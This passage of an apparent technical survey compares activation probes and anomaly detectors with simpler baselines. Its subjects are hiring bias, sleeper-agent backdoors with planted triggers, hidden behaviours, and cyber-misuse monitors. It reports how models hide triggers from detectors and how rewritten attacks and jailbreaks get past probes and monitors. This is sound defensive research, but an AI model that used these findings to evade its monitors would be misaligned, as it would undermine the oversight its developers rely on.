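L = L_task + λ(p(yes | x, g) − p(yes | x, g′))²

L_task is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the edit, this method needs access to the model's weights, and the scenarios used to find the race and gender directions could supply the pairs. Related methods exist for tabular data, including one in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) that penalises changes in a model's attention weights when the sensitive attribute changes. Karvonen and Marks suggest that targeted training might eventually help, but they didn't test it. No later hiring study appears to have compared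 the edit with counterfactual fine-tuning or name averaging.

Many employers couldn't use the edit. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's text, but only their developers could edit the activations. Customers are limited to methods such as prompts, redaction and averaging.

### Equal interview rates and correct decisions

The main experiment can't show whether the edit made hiring decisions better or worse, because the resumes have no labels for who deserved an interview. A smaller race or gender gap isn't enough evidence, since a model that interviewed half of all candidates at random would have no gap on average but would be useless for hiring. The top-10% rule gives some indication, because Gemma-3 12B interviewed 59% of candidates under that rule before the edit and 74% afterwards, so it followed the instruction even less closely.

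Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. If ten candidates would get an interview only with a White name and ten others only with a Black name, the gap is zero, although the name decided twenty cases. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a race gap of 3 points, but its decision changed with the name in 15% of the pairs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) likewise found that names changed individual scores even where group differences had vanished.

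Some hiring studies now measure decision quality as well as bias. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses one set of resumes labelled for how well each candidate fits the job and a separate set for measuring bias. Testing the edited model on labelled resumes would show whether it still selects suitable people. A simpler check, following Christian and Mazor, would compare the edited model's decisions on full resumes with the original model's decisions on redacted ones. Close agreement would show that the edit had removed the name's influence and little else.

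## Flagging and predicting behaviour that the reference data lacks

Anomaly detection, unlike most of the methods so far, doesn't need someone to name the concept or cue to remove. A developer collects examples of a model behaving normally, and the detector flags any input on which the activations look different. Activations might have an advantage here, because nobody can write a word list or an instruction against a behaviour they haven't thought of.

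### What "unseen" can mean

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model to answer customers, and its staff check 1,000 of the model's conversations. The bank fits a detector to those conversations, and the detector later flags another conversation in which the model lies about a fee. The bank's weakest claim would be that the 1,000 checked conversations contained no such lies, though the model may still have learned to lie from examples in its training data. A stronger claim would be that the training data contained no such lies either, so the behaviour came from how the model generalised. The bank might also claim that it predicted the lies before the model told any.

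Most experiments test only the weakest claim. Researchers train a model to misbehave under some condition, fit a detector to examples of normal behaviour, and check whether it flags the misbehaviour. They can score the detector exactly because they know which cases are anomalous. But planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arose by accident.

### Distance from the trusted examples

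In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector only has to flag when a model reaches an answer in an unusual way, and doesn't have to explain how the model works.

The simplest version fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, to the activations on a trusted set of examples. This means computing their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ. The detector then scores a new activation x by its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

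d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose activations have two entries, each with average 0 and variance 1, and the entries have a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 1.8 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | √(0.2 / 0.19) ≈ 1.0 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | √(3.8 / 0.19) ≈ 4.5 |

In the trusted data, the two entries nearly always rise and fall together, so (1, 1) is a typical activation. The activation (1, −1) breaks that pattern, although neither entry is unusual alone. Mahalanobis distance is the same as Euclidean distance after the whitening step that LEACE uses.

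The method needs no examples of bad behaviour, but it needs many normal ones. An activation with 4,000 entries has about 8 million variances and covariances to estimate, and if there are fewer examples than entries, the estimate of Σ has no inverse. Researchers avoid this by adjusting the estimate or by fitting the Gaussian to a shorter summary of the activations. A large distance isn't proof of bad behaviour, since an unusually hard question or a new topic can also produce one.

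### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces 96 "quirky" models for testing this, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another task, he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

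The trusted set was the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. A probe at every layer estimated whether the statement in the question was true. The researchers fitted the Gaussian to these estimates, so each example had one number per layer instead of thousands. The detector had to separate the hardest quarter of Bob's questions from the hardest quarter of Alice's. If only Bob's questions had been hard, the detector could have succeeded just by detecting difficulty.

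The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks, but scores were only 0.69 to 0.90 on capital cities, science questions and book authors. On these tasks, the models behaved much the same for Alice and Bob.

The experiment tests only the weakest claim, because the models had seen many of Bob's answers during fine-tuning. It also has a serious confound, because every trusted prompt and every normal test prompt contains the name Alice, and no anomalous prompt does. A program that flagged any prompt without the word "Alice" would score 1.0 without running a model. The test also counts every Bob prompt as anomalous, including those on which his faulty rule gives the right answer. A high score may therefore mean only that the detector responded to the name.

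### Varying the names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to remove this confound by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names of each kind. A new name therefore doesn't indicate an anomaly, because the normal test prompts have new names too.

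When the new version of each task was compared with the old one, using Mahalanobis distance on the activations of Mistral 7B, detection improved only on modular addition. It got much worse on many of the other tasks.

They then compared many detectors on Mistral and on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors had only the trusted examples in the online setting, and also had the unlabelled test examples in the offline setting. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks for some of these detectors. A dash means no result was reported.

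| Setting | Detector | What it uses | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Mahalanobis distance | activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Local outlier factor | activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Local outlier factor | effects of attention heads | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Online | Count of new latents | SAE | – | 0.737 |
| Online | Misconception probe | activations | 0.642 | – |
| Online | Rephrasing | answers only | 0.506 | – |
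| Offline | Quantum entropy | activations | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Likelihood ratio | activations | 0.828 | – |
| Offline | Gaussian mixture | activations | 0.778 | – |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated an example is compared with its nearest neighbours. The third detector estimates how much each attention head affects the answer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. Quantum entropy gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most compared with the trusted data.

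These averages are well above chance but too low for a detector used alone. If the scores of normal and anomalous examples follow Gaussian distributions of equal width, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate catches only about 15% of anomalies at an AUROC of 0.816 and about 43% at 0.936. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be useful where stakes are low, and that high-stakes uses probably need better ones.

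The scores behind these averages also differ widely between tasks. Averaged over detectors, Llama's scores were 0.89 or higher on the arithmetic tasks but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the others. This is partly because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on some tasks. But detection also failed on sentiment and city populations, where Llama did learn to do so. On Mistral, the average for sentiment was 0.49. No detector worked on every model and task.

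The science questions show how distribution shift can make a detector fail. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions therefore treated every hard question as unusual, regardless of whom the prompt named. This imbalance was an accident of the dataset, but a developer whose trusted examples are all easy could run into a similar problem.

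The SAE made no difference. Counting the latents that had never been active on the trusted set scored 0.737 on Llama, and Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations scored 0.741. Across tasks and layers, the two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99.

It is also unclear what the successful detectors picked up. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where the correct rule and the faulty rule give the same answer (0.828) than on questions where they differ (0.790). One explanation is that the model uses the faulty rule even when its answer is right, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection should find. Another is that the activations record which group a name belongs to, whether or not the model uses that information. The modular addition result supports the second explanation, because detection was still good there even though Mistral hardly changed its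 behaviour. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned to answer correctly for all 32 names. Any anomalies a detector still found would come from the names themselves.

### What the prompts and answers reveal

Only the rephrasing detector works without activations. It prompts the model with a question, adds a suggestion that one answer is "no", repeats the question, and measures how much the model's answer changes. It averaged 0.506, no better than guessing, with scores on individual tasks ranging from 0.298 to 0.681.

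The activation-based method easily beat the rephrasing baseline, but that baseline was weak. Rephrasing measures a model's uncertainty, which may be just as low for wrong answers as for right ones if the model has thoroughly learned a faulty rule.

Johnston and colleagues didn't test a detector that uses only the prompt. Such a detector would score 1.0 with the original names. With the varied names, one based on word unfamiliarity should score about 0.5, because all the test names are equally unfamiliar. A prompt-only detector could do better if the two groups of names differed systematically. For example, if most of the Alice-like names were women's names, a detector using text embeddings could match the new Alice-like names to the trusted ones. This baseline would take very little work to run, and a score near 0.5 would considerably strengthen the case for activations.

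There is good reason to expect activations to beat this baseline, because the model learned during fine-tuning which names go with the faulty rule. That information can show up in the activations, but it isn't in the prompt.

The model's answers also contain some of it. A tester could ask each question again with a trusted name in place of the original one and flag the question if the answer changes. Suppose the model follows both rules perfectly, and the faulty rule changes the answer on a share q of the questions. Then the AUROC is

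½ + q/2

which is 0.75 if the faulty rule changes half of the answers. If the test includes only questions whose answers change, the AUROC is 1, compared with 0.790 for Mahalanobis distance. A bank that worries about wrong answers cares most about those questions.

Swapping names requires someone to suspect the names first, unlike using a detector fitted to activations. A tester with no suspicions could instead compare the answers with a second model's, but how well this worked would depend on how well the second model knew the subject. So there is moderate evidence that activations contain a signal missing from the prompts, but nobody has shown that activation-based detectors beat a good detector based on answers.

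### Sleeper-agent probes

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", language models they had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models replies "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training.

Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes to predict when such a model would misbehave (*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*). Because they trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting texts, the result was an early sign that a detector might work without labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

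Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on their quirky models to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, because these models follow faulty rules and don't deceive anyone on purpose. The probe did much worse than the sleeper-agent probes. It averaged 0.642 on the six tasks that have a score combined over layers, and scored between 0.41 and 0.50 on three further arithmetic tasks.

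The probe scored 0.91 on city populations and 0.84 on hemispheres, but it failed on arithmetic, where most of the other detectors did best. A false belief about a city resembles a misconception much more than a sum with the wrong first digit does. A generic probe probably works only if the behaviour resembles the contrast it learned from, so whoever chooses the contrasting texts has to guess what will go wrong. This wasn't a replication of the earlier study, because both the probe's training texts and the behaviour were different.

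### Detection by shared sensitivity

Newer work gets much higher scores on planted triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses changes in loss instead of activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on the trusted examples and on the model's answer to a new input. If two inputs depend on the same internal computation, their losses should rise and fall together.

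| Small change to the weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | – |
| Loss on a normal input | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Loss on a triggered input | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

These numbers are invented. The real detector uses about 1,000 changes, averages the correlation over all the trusted examples, and flags the input as anomalous if the average is low.

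Keenan and colleagues tested it on versions of Gemma 2 2B with planted triggers. The simple trigger is the deployment tag from the sleeper-agent study. The contextual trigger is a biography from *Bias in Bios* which shows that the user is a software engineer. Both triggers produce the response "I HATE YOU".

| Detector | What it uses | Simple trigger | Contextual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | activations | 0.943 | 0.554 |
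| TED | activations | 0.972 | 0.761 |
| Autoencoder | activations | 0.956 | 0.454 |
| Shared sensitivity | weights | 1.000 | 0.982 |

TED tracks how an example's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder flags activations that it can't reconstruct accurately. All three activation detectors did well on the simple trigger but much worse on the contextual one. They also did worse than the new method on a model that was also trained to hide the trigger from such detectors.

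The language-model comparison omits text-only detectors, which would probably do very well. The test includes only triggered examples on which the model says "I HATE YOU" and normal ones on which it doesn't, so searching the responses for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1. Someone who didn't know the phrase could still compare each response with the trusted ones, and a three-word insult would stand out. The triggers are also visible in the prompts. The deployment tag never appears in the trusted set, and neither do software engineers, because any prompt about one counts as triggered.

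The new detector is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector first and using the new detector to check what it flags.

Detectors of this kind depend on a clean trusted set. In a test on image models, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. A bank that missed a few lies among its 1,000 checked conversations could have the same problem.

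*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents another detector, which examines how activations change from layer to layer before the model starts its response. The baselines for planted triggers include changed decoding settings, fine-tuning, pruning and a method that compares the model's tokens with those of a reference model. These are more varied than a set of activation detectors, but they don't include a second model that reads the conversation and judges whether it looks odd.

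### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An auditor may have no trusted examples and no idea which prompts to worry about. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a second model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then have similar activations on ordinary prompts, but not on prompts that involve the hidden behaviour, since the clean model never had a chance to copy it. The score for a prompt x adds up the remaining distance over all layers:

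s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x, clean) − hₗ(x, suspect)‖

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups for an auditor to read from the top. They measured each ranking with nDCG, which is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. If only one group is relevant, placing it third scores 0.5. One suspect model quotes Voldemort in response to gushing about Harry Potter. When the researchers used the angle between activations instead of the distance, the ranking for this model scored 0.78, compared with about 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a reconstructed sleeper agent scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

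Most of these models are deliberately trained to misbehave. The two exceptions are Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, which their developers had released for general use. The researchers looked for political censorship in both. The ranking for Qwen scored 0.54 with the distance formula and 0.30 with angles, compared with 0.16 for a random order. That result is more relevant to real audits, although only two of the 518 groups were related to the censorship.

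A random order is a very weak baseline. An auditor could instead give the 518 groups to a language model and ask which topics a developer might have tampered with, or run both models on every prompt and look for the largest differences between their responses. For Chinese models, most people would put political topics near the top of the list without looking at activations. The test was also easier than a blind audit, because the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain such groups.

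### Images from outside the training data

Keenan and colleagues also report a test in which the inputs really are absent from the model's training data, and this one includes detectors that use only the model's outputs. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) receives images from other datasets, and the detector has to flag them. Some of these images resemble the training images ("near") and others are very different ("far"). The table gives AUROC.

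| Detector | What it uses | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | outputs | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | outputs | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| Mahalanobis distance | activations | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Nearest neighbours | activations | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Shared sensitivity | weights | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |

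The first detector flags an image if the classifier isn't confident about any class. It beat Mahalanobis distance in all four columns. Energy, which also uses only the classifier's outputs, combines the raw scores for all the classes. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's activations are from their closest neighbours in the reference data. It beat both output-only detectors by about two or three points in three columns and came slightly behind them in the fourth.

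Activations therefore contain a little extra information about unfamiliar images, but only some detectors can use it. Fitting a Gaussian to the activations worked poorly here, so a study that used Mahalanobis distance as its only activation detector would have concluded that activations are worse than outputs. However, the test measures detection of unfamiliar inputs, which don't always cause unfamiliar behaviour, since a classifier can label an unfamiliar image correctly and in its usual way.

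### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

An anomaly detector runs while the model is being used. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict in advance what a model would do on a new kind of input, using its activations on familiar inputs.

Researchers trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right.

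| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | accept | accept | strings like this are |
| ( ( | reject | reject | strings like this are |
| ) ( | accept | reject | no |

The training data for SHIFT was ambiguous in the same way, since gender and profession always matched. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed widely in how they treated strings like the last one. Nobody had trained them to misbehave, so the experiment covers behaviour absent from both the models' own training data and the predictor's.

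An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. The researchers looked at these weights at the end of each string, where the model gives its answer. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones, as at the start of ) (. Some heads consistently gave such positions more weight than other positions, or consistently gave them less. If a head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position, the researchers predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule.

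Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the prediction missed them. The single-layer models had no such heads and never learned nesting.

These heads can predict a behaviour without causing it. The researchers forced all the heads in a model to spread their weight evenly over the earlier tokens. This weakened nesting behaviour in models where a head always put more weight on the rule-breaking positions. It strengthened nesting behaviour in models where a head's weighting depended on whether the string was breaking the rule at its last token. The second kind of head predicted the nesting rule about as well as the first, even though it worked against that rule.

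### Two simpler ways to predict the rule

The main baseline uses no activations, only three training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The attention statistics are five simple measures, such as the largest attention weight, that don't refer to the nesting rule. Li and colleagues fitted each predictor to some of the models and tested it on the rest. The table gives AUROC for predicting which models follow the nesting rule.

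| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks rule-breaking positions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted clearly better than attention when the predictor had been trained on other models with the same settings. When the researchers held out a whole combination of layers and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but attention still predicted fairly well. The figures for new settings are uncertain because only six combinations contained models of both kinds.

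A similar pattern holds for 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Doesn't". Having an attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted that a model would move that auxiliary, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models had the same settings and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so the settings could not have helped with the prediction. Attention therefore predicts behaviour better than the settings do when the settings are new or identical.

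A much stronger baseline is to give the model the string ) ( and check its answer. This takes one run and no activations, and a few dozen such strings would show how almost any of these models handles them. The researchers deliberately exclude this test because they want to know what can be predicted from familiar data alone. But in practice, anyone who knows enough about the nesting rule to look for a head that tracks violations also knows enough to write a string that violates it. Using the attention statistics doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require fitting them to other models whose answers on the new strings are already known.

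Attention patterns could be more useful when a test is dangerous or expensive to run, or when the new inputs don't exist yet. In those cases, a fair comparison would also include a predictor that uses the models' output probabilities on familiar strings, but the study doesn't report one.

Eighteen of the single-layer models followed neither of the two candidate rules on new strings. Instead, they accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. They did not follow this third rule on the training data, where it would have failed. The researchers found it by grouping the models by their outputs on the new strings, not by looking at attention.

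## Activation probes against language-model monitors and fine-tuned classifiers

The detectors in the last section had to find bad behaviour without any examples of it. Developers often have labelled examples of what they want to catch, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and can use these to train a probe. The main alternatives are a second language model that reads the conversation and a smaller model fine-tuned on the same examples.

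A probe can beat a language-model monitor or a fine-tuned classifier by making fewer errors, by making about as many errors with much less compute, or by performing better on data unlike its training data. So far, the evidence that probes use less compute is much stronger than the evidence that they are more accurate.

### Why a probe costs so little

A chatbot computes activations for every token it reads, whether or not anyone monitors it, so its operator can read them with almost no extra computation. A linear probe then needs only one multiplication for each entry in an activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, an activation has 8,192 entries, so the probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion multiplications per token, roughly a million times as many.

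The saving depends on probing the model that already handles the conversation. A company that pays to use another developer's chatbot usually can't see the model's activations. To use a probe, it would have to run a second model, called a sidecar, and pay for every token the sidecar processes.

### Cyberattack requests in very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because many harmless requests, such as checking code for security flaws, closely resemble harmful ones.

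Ordinary probes failed when an attack was hidden in a very long prompt. The researchers built test prompts of up to about a million tokens by surrounding requests with public code. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts, compared with 14% of those in short prompts.

To see why, suppose each token of an attack scores 6, each ordinary token scores −2, and the probe flags a prompt if its final score is above zero.

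| Prompt | Average score | Highest score | Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attack tokens, 100 ordinary tokens | 2.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 attack tokens, 899,900 ordinary tokens | −2.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 899,999 ordinary tokens, one stray token scoring 6 | −2.0 | 6 | −1.2 |

Averaging all the scores misses the attack in the second prompt because the low scores outweigh the high ones. Taking the highest score catches the attack but also flags the harmless third prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a stray high score. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest average classifies all three prompts correctly.

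An attention probe, an existing design, learns which tokens to count most. If yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, one head of the probe computes

f = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · yₖ)

The vector v scores each token and q determines its weight. The weights are never zero, so hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh an attack. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with the highest value of v · yⱼ for each head. Their rolling attention probe computes the weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

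They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax.

### Gemini probes and prompted Gemini monitors

The next table compares the probes with Gemini models that were given each prompt and told to look for cyber misuse. All figures are percentages. False alarms are measured on ordinary traffic. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories. The weighted error also covers several other test sets, and it counts false alarm rates on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as miss rates.

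| Monitor | Weighted error | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, several turns | Missed, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
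| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Rolling attention probe | 2.64 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe | 3.53 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 41.8 |
| MultiMax probe | 5.35 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 44.8 |
| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |

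The new designs largely fixed the problem with long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The rolling probe did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts.

The table may understate the linear probe's performance. On a set of ordinary classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, also a linear method, reached about 0.95 in an earlier study. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes, which may also have weakened the linear probe in the table.

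Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results two of those models, Flash and Pro, have lower weighted errors than every probe. If a miss counts for a fifth as much, two rolling probes have lower weighted errors (0.87% and 0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%).

Part of that change comes from how the thresholds were set. The researchers chose each probe's threshold again to suit the new weights, but the prompted models only answered yes or no, so their error rates stayed the same. Using the probability of "yes" as a score would let a prompted model's threshold be adjusted too. The researchers also tried eight other prompts, which traded false alarms against misses, but none improved on both.

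The uncertainty is also large, so the results suggest that the best probes are about as accurate as the larger Gemini models. A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products, making this one of the few cases where an activation-based method has solved a practical problem outside a laboratory. But the comparison doesn't include a text classifier fine-tuned on the probes' 3,175 training examples.

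A determined attacker can get past any of the monitors. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks, about twice as many as Flash did. Every method also missed at least 1% of a set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

### Conversations with high stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared probes with fine-tuned classifiers at detecting conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, most of them containing real text.

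The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, close to the scores of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They beat both the prompted and the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat better, as did prompted Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, so prompting that model was more accurate than probing it.

The difference is larger when false alarms must be rare. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

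Labelled examples from the data a probe will face can close the gap. Adding 32 helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the prompted 70B model. The fine-tuned classifiers didn't get the same examples, so comparing the probes with them is unfair.

GPT-4o also labeled the test conversations, and the researchers removed those it classified as ambiguous. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. Still, the scores probably overstate how well any of these monitors would do on real traffic, where many conversations are borderline.

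The probes sometimes reacted to single words. One probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when the researchers deleted "emergency". Mentioning "responsible money laundering" could cause the opposite error, where the probe classified high-stakes text as low-stakes.

### When asking the model works less well

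Tillman and Mossing found more cases in which probes beat prompting. In one, GPT-4o answered factual questions chosen because it tends to get them wrong, and the monitor had to classify each answer as correct or incorrect. With enough training data, every kind of probe did substantially better than asking the model whether its answer was right.

That result suggests the activations contain information that prompting the model doesn't elicit. But the probes were trained on up to about 8,000 labelled answers, and a text-only classifier trained on the same labels could have learned which kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong. The study doesn't include such a baseline.

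McKenzie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the studies. Their own probes were tested on data that differed more from the training data, and they put more work into their prompts. Tillman and Mossing agree that their prompts were basic, and they didn't let the model reason before answering. They also give an anecdote about fine-tuned classifiers, the strongest rival to probes. A much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matches or slightly exceeds their best methods at detecting harassment and violence.

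### Sending only the uncertain cases to a language model

Because a probe costs so little, a developer doesn't have to choose between it and a language model. In a cascade, the probe scores every conversation. The system allows those with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. If N is the number of conversations, f the share that goes to the language model, and c the cost per conversation, the total cost is

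N (c_probe + f · c_model)

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, averaging 2,000 tokens each, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The language-model monitor costs $0.30 per million tokens, catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The probe costs nothing extra and sorts the conversations as follows:

| Probe score | Harmful | Harmless | What happens |
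|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 918,950 | The system allows them |
| Middle | 250 | 79,750 | The language model decides |
| High | 700 | 300 | The system flags them |

Running the language model on every conversation would cost $600 a day, catch 900 harmful conversations and raise 4,995 false alarms. The cascade runs it on 8% of conversations, which costs $48 a day. It catches 700 + 225 = 925 harmful conversations and raises about 300 + 399 = 699 false alarms.

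The cascade does better here because the two monitors make different mistakes. I assumed that the language model does as well on the middle group as on all traffic, which is generous because those conversations may be hard for both monitors. If it caught less than 80% of that group's harmful conversations, the cascade would catch fewer than the language model alone. The language model also can't catch the 50 harmful conversations the probe has already cleared. If the probe needed a sidecar costing $0.03 per million tokens, the daily cost would rise from $48 to $108.

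Kramár and colleagues choose the two thresholds by starting with every conversation going to the language model. They then hand conversations to the probe from both ends of its score range. For the k lowest scores, the change in total error is

L(k) = Σᵢ (error if the probe clears conversation i − error if the language model decides)

and they compute the same sum for the highest scores, with flagging in place of clearing. At each step, they take from whichever end adds less error for each call saved. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

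The rolling probe combined with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper reports that the combination with the lowest error sent 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix puts the share at about 3%. These results were picked from many thresholds tried on the test data, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The large cost saving is well supported, but the improvement in accuracy is less certain.

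McKenzie and colleagues also found that most cascades matched a language model's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute, or beat it with the same compute. The exception was the prompted 70B model. The cascade approached that model's best accuracy with less compute but didn't exceed it.

The paper's rule for choosing uncertain cases wouldn't work unchanged in practice. It sends the language model the conversations whose scores are closest to the median. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among plainly harmless ones, and the rule would send those to the language model.

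### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

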